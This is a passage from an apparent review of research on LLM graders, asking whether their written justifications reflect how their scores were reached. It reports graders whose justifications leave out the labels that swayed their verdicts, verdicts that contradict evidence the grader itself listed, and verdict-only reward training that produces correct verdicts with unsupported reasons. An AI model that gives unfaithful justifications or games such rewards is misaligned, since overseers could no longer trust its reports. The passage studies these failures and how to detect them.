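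Graders don't always give their verdict first when they are expected to. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested small models that compared two responses. Three Qwen3 graders began with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. When the researchers forced a verdict at the first token on such pairs, swapping the order of the responses changed it in 89.7% of cases. When they let the grader write first, swapping changed it in 47.5%, so the writing clearly affected the verdict. Some graders opened with one verdict and then reasoned their way to the other, on up to 5.5% of pairs. A developer who wants to know whether the text came before the score therefore has to check the outputs as well as the prompt.

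A justification written before the score can influence the score, but may not be the original reason for it. Suppose a grader has a strong tendency to give a 5 to any essay with neat headings. It will usually praise the essay and then give it a 5. The 5 depends on the praise, since the grader would probably give a lower score if a developer replaced the praise with criticism. But the grader praised the essay because of the headings, which may not appear in the justification at all.

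Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, measured how firmly the written reasoning fixes the verdict. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b checked facts by writing its reasoning and then one of four verdicts. In all 279 responses, the chosen verdict had a probability of at least 0.99998 when the model began to write it. The verdict therefore only restated a conclusion already fixed in the reasoning, but the probabilities can't show whether the model reached that conclusion while writing or before it started.

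Some evidence suggests that outcomes can be partly settled early in a model's reasoning. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) trained simple classifiers on models' internal states and could predict after a few tokens of reasoning whether the final answer would be correct. These models were answering questions rather than grading, and the classifiers may partly have detected how hard each question was.

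### Scoring first and explaining first

If writing an explanation contributed much to the assessment, graders should usually do better when they explain first. Several results described earlier show the opposite. One of them, from *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, is especially relevant to length.

The researchers had a 32-billion-parameter model score short AI-written passages from 0 to 2, for example on whether a passage was fluent or contained a given concept, such as carrots. The model's scores matched the researchers' own ratings better when the score came first, though the researchers don't say by how much. The new prompt also made the explanation optional, and a judgment of about 10 tokens had room for little more than the score.

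Although the grader wrote almost nothing, its agreement with the human ratings was 0.78 for the presence of a concept and 0.62 for fluency, but only 0.46 for whether the passage followed its instruction. These figures are weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. They show that a very short output can accompany a reasonably accurate score. This may not hold for harder tasks, because spotting carrots in a short passage is much easier than marking an essay.

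*FeedEval* (2026) reports a similar result for essays. It trained two models with 8 billion parameters to score essays and write feedback, and the models scored less accurately when they wrote the feedback before the score. Among the feedback-first models, however, those trained on better feedback scored more accurately. Writing good feedback may help a model choose the score, or good feedback may simply be better training material.

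In *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring*, the researchers rated the explanations on several qualities, including how well they justified the score and how completely they covered the relevant aspects of the essay. Explanations written after the score also did better on every quality than those written before it, presumably because the model could fit them to a score it had already given. Readers who assume that a full, convincing explanation produced the score would therefore often be wrong.

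### Influences that justifications leave out

One way to test a justification is to change something that should not affect the verdict and see whether the justification mentions its influence. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, did this with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models compared 100 pairs of answers to questions from Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories. The researchers labelled each text with a sentence about, for example, its date (1950 or 2025) or its author (a person, an expert, a language model or unknown), then swapped the labels without changing the texts.

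The table shows, for some of these conditions, how often the grader chose the first text. If the labels had no influence, the two percentages in each row would be the same.

| Grader and texts | Labels | First text has the first label | Labels swapped | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answers | 2025, 1950 | 72% | 42% | 30 |
| GPT-4o, answers | Expert, unknown | 62% | 44% | 18 |
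| GPT-4o, stories | 2025, 1950 | 77% | 61% | 16 |
| Gemini, answers | 2025, 1950 | 58% | 42% | 16 |
| Gemini, stories | 2025, 1950 | 77% | 73% | 4 |
| Gemini, stories | Person, language model | 83% | 61% | 22 |

For GPT-4o, swapping the dates on the Reddit answers changed at least 30 of the 100 verdicts. The true number could be higher because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Other differences were only 3 to 7 points, which may be due to chance with so few pairs.

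None of the justifications mentioned a label as a reason, even for the pairs where the label decided the verdict. They instead credited the chosen text with qualities such as clarity, fluency or completeness.

The omission of the date is less surprising given the prompt, which asked the grader to choose first and then briefly explain why the chosen response was better. A grader could do this by describing the response's merits, without listing everything that swayed its choice. The date may also be a fair consideration for a factual question, since an answer from 1950 could be out of date. But the justification still doesn't show how the grader reached its verdict, and a longer one might well have added more praise for clarity without mentioning the date.

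### Reasons for a preference between equivalent texts

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tried to make graders commit to their evidence before they scored. In most of their experiments, five small open models compared two paraphrases of the same summary, so a tie was the sensible verdict. Labels marked one as coming from a language model and the other as coming from an older summarising program. The researchers hid the labels, showed them, swapped them, replaced them with meaningless badges, or showed swapped labels first and then revealed the true ones.

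They compared three ways of grading:

- In the direct version, the grader gave a verdict and explained it in two to four sentences.
- The criteria version told the grader to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency.
- In the evidence-first version, the grader wrote notes on each criterion and quoted the passages that supported them, without giving a verdict. It then scored each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion using only those notes, which it could no longer change, and the total decided the verdict.

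| Result, range across five graders | Direct | Criteria | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the summaries a tie, labels hidden | About 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Changed the verdict once the true labels appeared | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Explanation echoed padding added to one summary | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |

In the direct version, the graders almost never called a tie, although the prompt allowed ties. They picked one of two nearly equivalent summaries and then wrote several sentences on why it was better. This is the clearest case of a justification that looks like it came from a comparison even though the summaries hardly differed.

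The evidence-first graders rarely changed their verdicts when the true labels appeared. This may be partly because they called most pairs a tie and had no preference to revise. But the criteria version also produced mostly ties when the labels were hidden, and its verdicts changed about as often as those of the direct version, so fixing the evidence first probably helped too.

It is less clear that the labels caused all the changes in the other two versions. Swapped labels had barely moved the direct verdicts towards the falsely favoured summary, compared with no labels, yet about four-fifths of the verdicts changed after the reveal. Some graders may have changed their answers just because they were asked again.

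When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, the criteria version's explanations echoed the padding most often, and its verdicts shifted most towards the longer summary. A list of criteria may have given the graders more ways to justify padding, for example as completeness. However, the prompt that Tapwal and colleagues print for this version puts the verdict before the explanation, so the result is not a good test of reasoning first.

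Explanations also changed between conditions when the verdict stayed the same. Tapwal and colleagues report an average distance between the explanations of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By their formula, explanations that far apart would be nearly opposite in meaning, which is hard to believe when both support the same verdict. The wording evidently varied, but the figure is a poor measure of how much.

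All five graders had 9 billion parameters or fewer, and the study gives no confidence intervals. Nothing seems to have enforced the instruction to score only from the notes, since the printed prompt still includes the summaries. Even so, the evidence-first version comes closest to a justification whose length could reflect the assessment, because the score is supposed to depend only on the notes.

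### Verdicts against the evidence the grader listed

A grader that writes down the evidence first may still give a verdict that doesn't match it. Xu's main experiment used 150 claims for which a fact-checking dataset contained evidence on both sides. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The graders could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient, and the prompt included an instruction not to treat conflicting evidence as a refutation.

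Four recent models still gave a one-sided verdict on 21% to 48% of these claims. Xu then had each model list the evidence for and against each claim, and gave it both that list and the original evidence when it judged the claim.

| Grader | One-sided verdicts without a list | One-sided verdicts with a list | Of these, the model's own list had opposing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 44 | 27 | 18 |
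| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45 | 33 | 23 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72 | 58 | 27 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 32 | 37 | 13 |

The lists influenced the verdicts, since three of the four models gave fewer one-sided ones. Mistral gave slightly more, which could be chance. But in two-thirds of the cases where GPT-5.6 Terra gave a one-sided verdict, it had listed evidence for the other side, typically two items. In grading, this would be like a model writing that the student got the light wrong and then giving the answer a 5.

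The lists also led GPT-5.6 Terra to mislabel more evidence as conflicting when it pointed one way. The share of such mistakes rose from 9% to 20%, so some of the model's improvement on mixed claims came from using the "conflicting" label more often overall.

The models could often identify the conflict without a list, too. In a separate conversation, Xu asked them whether the evidence contained material support and material refutation, with a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra found both in 29 of the 44 claims on which it had given a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. On claims where the evidence was one-sided and the model had judged it correctly, they found both in only 7.5% and 11.6% of cases, respectively. The other two models failed a check on whether this question worked for them. Because the question prompted the models to look for conflict, their answers can't show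 that they had identified it while reaching the verdict.

Some of these verdicts may have been reasonable, since a careful judge can list two minor objections and still decide that the rest of the evidence outweighs them. The dataset's labels are also uncertain. When two people reviewed 20 of the claims, one thought three should keep the verdict of conflicting evidence and the other thought two should, but they did not pick any of the same claims.

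### Feedback that agrees with the score

A weaker test is whether the justification fits the score. In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) had six GPT and Llama models grade more than 5,000 student essays and explain the scores. Another model then classified the explanations' comments on traits such as content, organisation and language as praise or criticism.

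Essays with higher scores mostly received more praise and less criticism. In one collection of essays by university students learning English, criticism of most aspects nearly disappeared at the top scores. The pattern was weaker elsewhere, particularly for remarks on word choice, sentence fluency and conventions in a set of school essays.

The models' scores agreed poorly with human ones. The two human raters of the school essays reached 0.72 with each other on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily, while no model exceeded 0.34 with human raters on any collection. The models' feedback could fit their scores even when the scores were wrong. They tended to be too generous to short, undeveloped essays, often remarking that the essay addressed the question, and too harsh on good essays with small language errors, which they pointed out in the feedback.

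Mathew and colleagues also used the counts of praise and criticism to predict each model's scores, and found that the kinds of remark associated with the scores differed between models. On one task, GPT-4.1's scores were most strongly associated with praise for ideas, and GPT-3.5's with criticism of spelling, grammar and similar conventions. They take this as evidence that the feedback reflects the logic behind the scores. It may, but a model that chose the score first and then wrote praise or criticism to match would produce the same correlations.

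Human markers may also write their reasons after choosing a score. Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026), in *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, examined 400 grading records from ten tutors who marked 100 stories by secondary school students. The tutors scored ten criteria, wrote comments and highlighted passages as evidence. The researchers rebuilt each score from the criteria and passages, then removed parts to see how the score changed. Removing an important criterion, such as description, lowered the rebuilt score by about 25% on average, but removing passages hardly changed it. The researchers suggest that the tutors may have highlighted passages mainly to justify scores they had already chosen.

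This result is largely due to the formula, which gives every passage under a criterion the same value, the share of the available marks that the tutor awarded for that criterion, and then averages those values. If a tutor gave a third of the marks for characters and highlighted four passages, the average is one third, and it stays one third after the researchers remove three of them. Talsania and colleagues describe the method as a diagnostic that can't show what caused the scores.

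In the same records, the number of passages the tutors highlighted under each criterion, which bears more directly on length, explained only about 16% of the variation in total scores. One tutor highlighted four passages on characters in a story that earned a third of the marks for them, but only one passage on theme in another story that earned full marks for it. The tutor may well have judged both criteria with equal care and found more to highlight in the weaker work.

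### What length can and cannot reveal

A long justification can accompany a careless score. In Tapwal and colleagues' direct version, the graders wrote several sentences to support preferences they mostly gave up when the labels changed. A model can even explain a score it had no part in choosing, as in *Through the Judge's Eyes*. A rule that rewards long justifications would favour graders that are good at writing them, even for scores they reached carelessly or did not choose.

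A short justification can also follow a careful assessment that the reader never sees. The assessment may be in a hidden reasoning trace, or it may have left no text at all. When Mukherjee and Sitaram edited graders' internal activations, the verdicts changed. Verdicts therefore depend on computation that never appears as words, though that computation isn't necessarily a careful reading.

A justification's length is most informative when the grader writes it before the score, has no hidden reasoning trace and has no length set by the prompt. Each token then adds a round of computation before the score, so a bare "Partly correct" means the grader used very few rounds, though it may not have needed more. If the prompt does set the length, as Wang and colleagues' comparison of prompt formats showed it can, a short justification mostly reflects the prompt.

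### Using a justification to check a score

A justification can still help a reader check a score even if it played no part in producing that score. The justification "Names chlorophyll, but claims it absorbs green light" makes two claims about the biology answer. A teacher can check both in a few seconds and see that the rubric gives such an answer a 3. It doesn't matter to the student whether the model wrote the justification before or after the score.

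Xu's study offers some support. In a test with three older graders, Xu had one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, separately break each claim into parts and record whether the evidence for each part was mixed. The graders had not used this record in their original verdicts, but it helped identify the one-sided verdicts that the dataset counted as unjustified. Adding it to the graders' stated confidence raised the AUROC from 0.694 to 0.780.

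The check has to ask about something specific. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three language models rated other models' explanations of why they had denied a request. When asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings barely distinguished explanations that gave the real reasons from those that didn't (an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.56). One of the three reached an AUROC of 0.96 when asked a more concrete question, whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved. A second model asked whether a grader's justification seems right is therefore likely to approve almost everything. It might approve less if asked about a specific claim, such as whether the student really wrote that chlorophyll absorbs green light.

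A prompt can ask the grader to show how it reached the score. The prompt in *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) has the grader record what it observed in the essay, explain how this fits the rubric, and only then give a score from 0 to 4. If the essay is close to a boundary, the grader must also explain why the neighbouring score fits less well. A reader can check each of these statements against the essay, which isn't possible with a justification like "Partly correct".

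Checking the reasons in a justification can't reveal a reason it leaves out. If a grader gives a story a higher score because a label says a person wrote it, but its justification truthfully praises the dialogue, the justification will pass the check. To detect the label's effect, the reader would have to remove the label and have the grader score the story again.

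## Whether more reasoning gives better scores

The third premise in the case against terse scores is that scores given with little assessment are less accurate. To test it, researchers have to make the same grader reason more or less about the same items. Observing how long graders reason by default isn't enough, because they often reason longer about hard items and make more mistakes on them.

### How difficulty can hide a benefit

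Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built an easy and a hard set of comparisons from the same 650 questions. In the easy set, six models of very different ability answered each question. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers, so they were similar in quality.

Twenty graduate-level researchers compared answers to 50 of the questions, taking an average of 7.3 minutes per easy pair and 10.4 minutes per hard pair. When different people judged the same two answers in opposite orders, their verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. The researchers disagreed more on the pairs that took longer, but that doesn't mean they should have spent less time on them.

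The same thing can happen with a grader's reasoning. Suppose these are its average grading errors on two kinds of answer:

| | Brief reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Clear answers | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Ambiguous answers | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Long reasoning reduces the error on both clear and ambiguous answers. But if the grader reasons briefly about clear answers and at length about ambiguous ones, the average error will be 0.2 for short traces and 0.7 for long ones. Correlations between trace length and error, such as those Larionov and colleagues reported, can therefore understate the benefit of reasoning or make reasoning appear to increase error.

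### Switching reasoning on

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen 3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. These models have an optional thinking mode, in which they write a reasoning trace before answering. Each model chose the better of two answers from RewardBench, using the same prompt with thinking mode on and off, and saw every pair in both orders. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

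| Grader | Thinking | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Off | 64.0 | 44.5 | 47.8 | 51.5 | 51.9 |
| 0.6 billion | On | 83.0 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 70.3 | 62.0 |
| 1.7 billion | Off | 86.5 | 46.6 | 71.6 | 65.8 | 67.6 |
| 1.7 billion | On | 93.0 | 60.1 | 71.7 | 86.9 | 77.9 |
| 4 billion | Off | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 |
| 4 billion | On | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 |

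All three averages rose by about 10 points. The smallest model gained 19 points on ordinary chat and only 2 on hard chat. The largest gained 19 points on hard chat but only 1 on ordinary chat, where it was already right about 95% of the pairs. Thinking seems to help most where a grader has room to improve and enough ability to use the extra steps. Jayarao and colleagues write that the gap was consistently largest on hard chat, but in their figures all three models gained more on the reasoning category, which covers mathematics and programming.

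Extra computation alone helped much less than thinking. Combining several verdicts that the 4-billion-parameter model gave without thinking tripled the computation and raised the average only to 80.0%. Thinking took between 1.5 and 2.5 times the original computation. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt took far more computation and raised the average to 83.6%.

Thinking also did little for safety comparisons, where a detailed rubric worked better for the two larger models. With a rubric and no thinking, the 4-billion-parameter model got 95.3% of these pairs right. Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to safety judgments depending on a policy, for example about which requests a chatbot should refuse. A grader that hasn't seen the policy can't work it out just by thinking longer.

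With thinking on, the 4-billion-parameter model's error rate on the reasoning category fell from 22.9% to 3.9%, so most of the errors it made without thinking were not due to inability. That fits the definition of laziness, although the user had limited the grader by switching thinking off. The smallest model still got more than half of the hard chat pairs wrong after thinking, which looks like inability.

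### Small and frontier graders

Larger and newer models gained much less from more reasoning in Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026). Apollo, an AI safety organisation, had 16 models read 2,904 records of AI coding sessions, each containing a deliberately inserted failure, such as an exposed password. The models scored each failure's severity from 1 to 10, once with thinking off and once with thinking set to high.

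Turning thinking on raised the small models' rank correlations with the reference scores by 0.06 to 0.09. Without thinking, the correlations for Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini were only 0.69, 0.67 and 0.72. Most of the frontier models hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 5 reached 0.89 without thinking. With thinking, Claude Opus 4.8's correlation rose by 0.012 and its average grading error fell by 0.12 points. GPT-5.5's error fell by 0.05 points, for an extra $0.10 per score.

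"Accuracy" here means agreement with a separate set of language models, which were told what failure the researchers had inserted. Apollo's staff agreed with these models' severity scores in 99 of the 100 cases they checked by hand. But a grader could still score high on accuracy by sharing the models' biases.

Apollo Research suggests that the frontier models gained so little because the output format already made them reason. Every grader had to write a detailed, structured rationale and typically first committed to a score 60% to 80% of the way through its output. Even with thinking off, a grader therefore wrote most of its assessment before the score.

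Across the 16 graders, the average rationale length ranged from about 1,100 to 2,800 characters. Length was almost unrelated to quality, with a correlation of 0.11 with agreement with the reference ranking. Apollo takes this as support for the view that a rationale's structure matters and its length doesn't. That remains a guess, because the comparison included no run without the rationale.

### From medium to high effort

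Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether a grader that already reasons benefits from reasoning more. They ran three inexpensive graders on 5,003 judgments from nine collections of texts, first at the providers' default settings and then at high effort. The default was medium effort for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. High effort lengthened Luna's average reasoning trace from about 100 tokens to 180, and Gemini's from about 600 to 1,770.

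No grader's overall accuracy changed by more than 0.5 percentage points. Of the 27 comparisons between settings, one for each grader on each collection, accuracy rose in 12 and fell in 15. After correction for the number of comparisons, the only statistically significant change was Gemini's gain of 2.5 points on essays by learners of English, where its default accuracy had been about 30%. Gemini's high-effort run cost twice as much overall as its default run.

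The third grader, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, is a weaker test because its default was already close to high effort. Its accuracy on the learners' essays fell by 1.9 points at high effort, when it used more reasoning tokens than by default, and by 2.3 points at medium effort, when it used fewer. The amount of reasoning can't easily explain both falls. The default run was eight days before the other two, and different providers handled many of the requests.

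Graders also change their verdicts when effort stays the same. When Rao and Callison-Burch repeated a sample of requests to Luna, it returned its original verdict 83.6% of the time at the default setting and 83.7% of the time at high effort. Anyone who ran each setting once and counted the changed verdicts could mistake this variation for an effect of reasoning.

More reasoning did not remove the errors that the graders shared, either. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at the cases where Jev, the classifier-like system, was most confidently wrong. The three language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev 96.0% of the time at their default settings and 97.2% at high effort. If too little reasoning had caused these errors, more reasoning should have corrected some of them. They suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions that the rubrics left out, though they call this account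 exploratory. If so, the graders lacked some of the criteria they needed, as did the small Qwen models that judged safety without a rubric.

Changing the task format affected accuracy on the learners' essays more than changing the reasoning effort did. When the graders scored all the criteria in one request instead of separately, accuracy on the essays rose by 5.9 points for Luna and 6.1 for Gemini. The total cost of grading the nine collections fell by more than 40%. On the other collections, the change did not help these two graders overall.

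### Removing the explanation

Feng and colleagues varied the graders' visible text by comparing their usual prompt, which asked for an explanation and then a verdict, with one that asked for the verdict alone. They measured inconsistency, the share of pairs on which a grader's preference changed when the two answers swapped places. The table covers six of the thirteen graders.

| Grader | Easy, explained | Easy, verdict only | Hard, explained | Hard, verdict only |
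|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 8.2% | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7% | 12.9% | 46.7% | 34.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 15.2% | 50.2% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 12.9% | 38.8% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2% | 18.0% | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 36.4% | 57.3% | 62.5% |

On easy pairs, ten of the thirteen graders became less consistent when they did not write an explanation. On hard pairs, seven became less consistent and six became more consistent. Feng and colleagues attribute the split to ability, arguing that weaker models need the explanation and top models do not. The results fit that account poorly. Qwen3-4B hardly changed, while the larger Qwen3-30B became much less consistent. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini improved the most, even though they were among the least consistent graders on hard pairs when they wrote explanations.

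The change for Gemini 2.5 Pro may be small simply because removing the explanation left the model's hidden reasoning in place. Apollo notes that users can't fully switch off this model's thinking.

A grader can also be consistent without being accurate. One that called every pair a tie would be perfectly consistent by this measure, because a tie remains a tie when the answers swap places. Across the thirteen models, the less consistent graders did tend to make more errors on questions with known preferences (rank correlation 0.89), but this doesn't mean that DeepSeek-V3 became more accurate when it stopped explaining.

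### Why the results differ

Part of the conflict comes from how much reasoning the graders started with. Jayarao and colleagues compared thinking with no thinking, while Rao and Callison-Burch compared a moderate amount with a larger one. Both results make sense if a short trace catches most of the errors a grader can catch. Rao and Callison-Burch ran no grader without reasoning, so we can't tell from their study whether the first hundred tokens helped. Feng and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b at three levels of effort and found that more reasoning improved its consistency only slightly.

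Model size matters too. Apollo's study is the best evidence for this, because it tested small and large models on the same task under the same two settings. The frontier models may reason enough while reading the text and writing the rationale that a separate trace adds little. But the two Qwen models in Feng and colleagues' study show that size doesn't explain everything.

The task probably explains much of the rest. Thinking helped the Qwen graders most with mathematics and programming, where a grader can find an error by working through the solution. Most of Rao and Callison-Burch's collections contain conversations, essays or chatbot replies, where the difficulty is often knowing what standard the human raters applied.

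Apollo's explanation based on output format is plausible for the frontier models, but it can't be complete, because the small models wrote the same kind of rationale and still gained from thinking. It also can't explain why step-by-step reasoning did not improve accuracy in Landesberg's small trial, even though the original output was only six tokens long.

The third premise therefore holds best for small graders that do no reasoning before judging something they could check step by step. When a strong grader already does some reasoning, a shorter trace is weak evidence that its score is less accurate. We can also infer little from these experiments about the length of a justification written after the score, because the researchers mostly changed the text before it.

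### Training that rewards only the verdict

A grader can also learn to skip the assessment. Developers often train graders with reinforcement learning. The model judges each example several times, and training makes higher-reward outputs more likely. The simplest reward for a pairwise grader is 1 if its verdict matches the human preference and 0 if it doesn't.

A common method compares each output with the others in its group:

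advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a grader judges one pair of answers eight times and is right five times. Three of those times it found a factual error in the worse answer, and twice it picked the longer answer. With a reward of 1 for a correct judgment and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so all five correct judgments get an advantage of (1 − 0.625) / 0.484 ≈ 0.77. Training therefore reinforces the two judgments based on length as strongly as the three based on the error. If all eight judgments are right, every advantage is 0, so this reward doesn't reinforce careful judgments over careless ones.

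Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that reaching the right answer through bad reasoning is a bigger problem for graders than for models that solve mathematics problems. A grader that guesses which of two responses is better will be right half the time, while a mathematics problem usually has so many possible answers that a model rarely finds the right one through bad reasoning.

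Researchers used a separate language model to compare graders' explanations with comments by people who had judged the same pairs. In one example, the grader called two accounts of the French Revolution factually correct and preferred the one with the better structure. The person preferred the same account because the other contained historical errors. The rate of correct verdicts with flawed explanations was 26.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained to grade. The model making the comparison may have counted some sound reasons as flawed because the human comment didn't mention them.

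In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked a grader's stated reasons during training. They taught Qwen3-8B to list the differences between two answers, turn the important ones into criteria, judge both answers against those criteria and then pick one. They then continued training it with different rewards. For comparison, they used reference lists of the important differences that a much larger model had written.

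When the reward depended only on the verdict, the grader's verdict reward stayed about as high as that of the version trained with the full RightDiff method. But over 200 training steps, its stated differences matched the reference lists less and less. The table shows the results after training. "Unsupported" is the percentage of correct verdicts that had no evidence matching the reference. The RM-Bench benchmark tests whether style sways a grader.

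| Training | RewardBench accuracy | RM-Bench accuracy | Unsupported | Differences stated per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 84.2% | 73.5% | 11.5% | 3.2 |
| Verdict rewarded | 85.4% | 71.8% | 21.6% | 2.5 |
| Reasons also rewarded, no limit | 85.8% | 75.2% | 6.8% | 8.1 |
| Full RightDiff | 86.1% | 76.1% | 5.1% | 3.3 |

With verdict-only training, the grader listed fewer differences, and the share of those that were unsupported nearly doubled, yet its RewardBench score improved. On another set of pairs where human raters had agreed, accuracy rose from 74.5% to 75.1%, while the share of key reference points the grader mentioned fell from 68.3% to 54.1%.

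The fall on RM-Bench suggests that the grader became worse at comparing the answers, not just at describing the comparison, because the benchmark tests how well a grader judges pairs in which style could mislead it.

### Rewarding reasons without rewarding padding

RightDiff adds a reward for the reasons but pays it only when the verdict is right:

reward = V × S / K

V is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. K is the number of points in the reference list, and S is the total credit for how well the grader's statements match those points, with at most 1 for each. If the list has four points and the grader matches two fully and one by half, S is 2.5, and the reward is 0.625 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. A correct guess with no relevant reasons also gets a reward of 0, because S is 0.

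This kind of reward can encourage padding, because each additional statement is another chance to match a reference point. To prevent this, the full version counts only as many statements as there are reference points. Without that limit, the grader listed 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3 and was slightly less accurate. The full version also lets each statement match only one reference point. Without that rule, vague statements could match several points, and the unsupported share rose from 5.1% to 9.4%.

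The unsupported share is low partly because Chen, Huang and colleagues trained the grader to match reference lists of this kind. The 4.3-point advantage over verdict-only training on RM-Bench is better evidence that the grader learned to judge more carefully.

Wang, Wang and colleagues give their grader a bonus for a correct verdict if its main points are similar enough to those in a person's comments. They found that rewarding the grader only for how many of the person's points it covered tended to encourage gaming, so their similarity measure also counts how many of the grader's own points the person had made. After about 70 training steps, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters judged consistently better with the bonus than without it.

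On 49 examples that the researchers had labelled, GPT-5 mini correctly judged whether an explanation was right 86% of the time when it compared the explanation's main points with a human comment, but only 49% of the time when it was asked directly.

Human comments are expensive, so Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, used 12,000 examples with comments and 48,000 with only a preferred answer. A second model learns from the comments to list the key points that a good explanation should cover. It then checks which points the grader covered correctly (m), left out (u) or got wrong (e), and calculates a score:

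score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

An explanation that covers three points correctly, leaves out one and gets one wrong scores 6 / 9 ≈ 0.67. As in the other methods, the score counts only when the verdict is right. Graders trained with this score were more accurate across seven benchmarks than graders trained on verdicts alone. However, the score does not itself discourage padding, because an irrelevant remark doesn't change the number of correct, missing or wrong points.

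How much a grader writes therefore depends partly on what its developers rewarded. The RightDiff versions that listed 2.5 and 8.1 differences per pair had almost the same accuracy on RewardBench, so a reader who judged their effort by length would have learned little about the quality of their verdicts.

### Reasoning without words

Some graders reason without producing any text to measure. In *Judging in Latent Space*, Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a pairwise grader called LatentGRM to do this. At each step, LatentGRM uses a weighted mixture of the numerical representations of many tokens instead of choosing a single token, so one step can replace about eight tokens of written assessment. It gives its verdict after the last step.

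The researchers compared LatentGRM with a grader trained on the same examples that wrote out its assessments. With 8 billion parameters and a majority vote over five attempts, LatentGRM averaged 69.0% on eight sets of comparisons, and the grader that wrote out its assessments averaged 68.1%. On the four sets where the researchers measured length, LatentGRM's reasoning took about a ninth as many steps.

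The compressed steps seem to contain part of the assessment. For 398 pairs of answers, Yuan and colleagues changed one criterion in the rubric to favour a particular answer, and LatentGRM's preferences shifted towards that answer. When they restored the original rubric but kept the compressed steps produced under the changed one, the model's preferences still shifted towards the favoured answer, so the steps themselves had influenced the verdict.

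A separate model can turn the compressed steps into a written assessment afterwards. That model also receives the rubric and both answers, so some of what it writes may come from its own reading of them. The length of its text depends on how the researchers trained it, so readers can't use that length to judge how much assessment LatentGRM did before the verdict.

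## How to detect low-effort grading

A developer should combine justification length with other checks, because length alone can't show that a grader skipped its assessment. The table lists these checks in rough order of cost. "Published" means researchers have already used the check on language model graders, though not always to look for laziness. "Adapted" means they have used a similar check, and "new" means the check is a proposal with no published test.

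| Check | What it needs | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Justification length at each score | Existing records | New |
| Constant, missing and off-scale scores | Existing records | Published |
| Whether justifications name something specific | Existing records, a second model | Adapted |
| Whether shorter justifications of the same item go with larger errors | Repeated grading, reference scores | New |
| Withholding or replacing material | Regrading with altered prompts | Published |
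| Planting known faults | Altered items | Published |

### Length at each score

A developer with a few thousand old grades can start by plotting justification length separately for each score. These plots can show that a grader writes very little at both ends of the scale, a pattern for which the correlation between length and score can be zero. All the grades should come from the same model and prompt, since changing either can change the length.

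The next step is to compare each justification only with others at the same score:

relative length = log₂(length / median length at that score)

Suppose the median justification is 20 words for a score of 5 and 90 words for a 3. A 25-word justification then has a relative length of +0.32 with a 5 and −1.85 with a 3, so it is slightly long for a 5 but very short for a 3. A fixed cut-off of 30 words would flag most of the 5s, including those that needed little explanation.

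The prompt can also make justifications shorter at the top of the scale. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026), seven models graded projects on 26 criteria. They had to cite evidence for every criterion, but say what was wrong only where they took off marks. Full marks therefore required less writing, however carefully the grader had read the project.

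This comparison won't catch a grader that gives all its 5s carelessly, because all their justifications will be short and none will stand out. It is also informative only if the lengths vary enough. In *Beyond Score Accuracy*, the standard deviation of the models' feedback length was only 6 to 12 words, so a "short" comment might be just one clause shorter than a typical one.

### Constant scores

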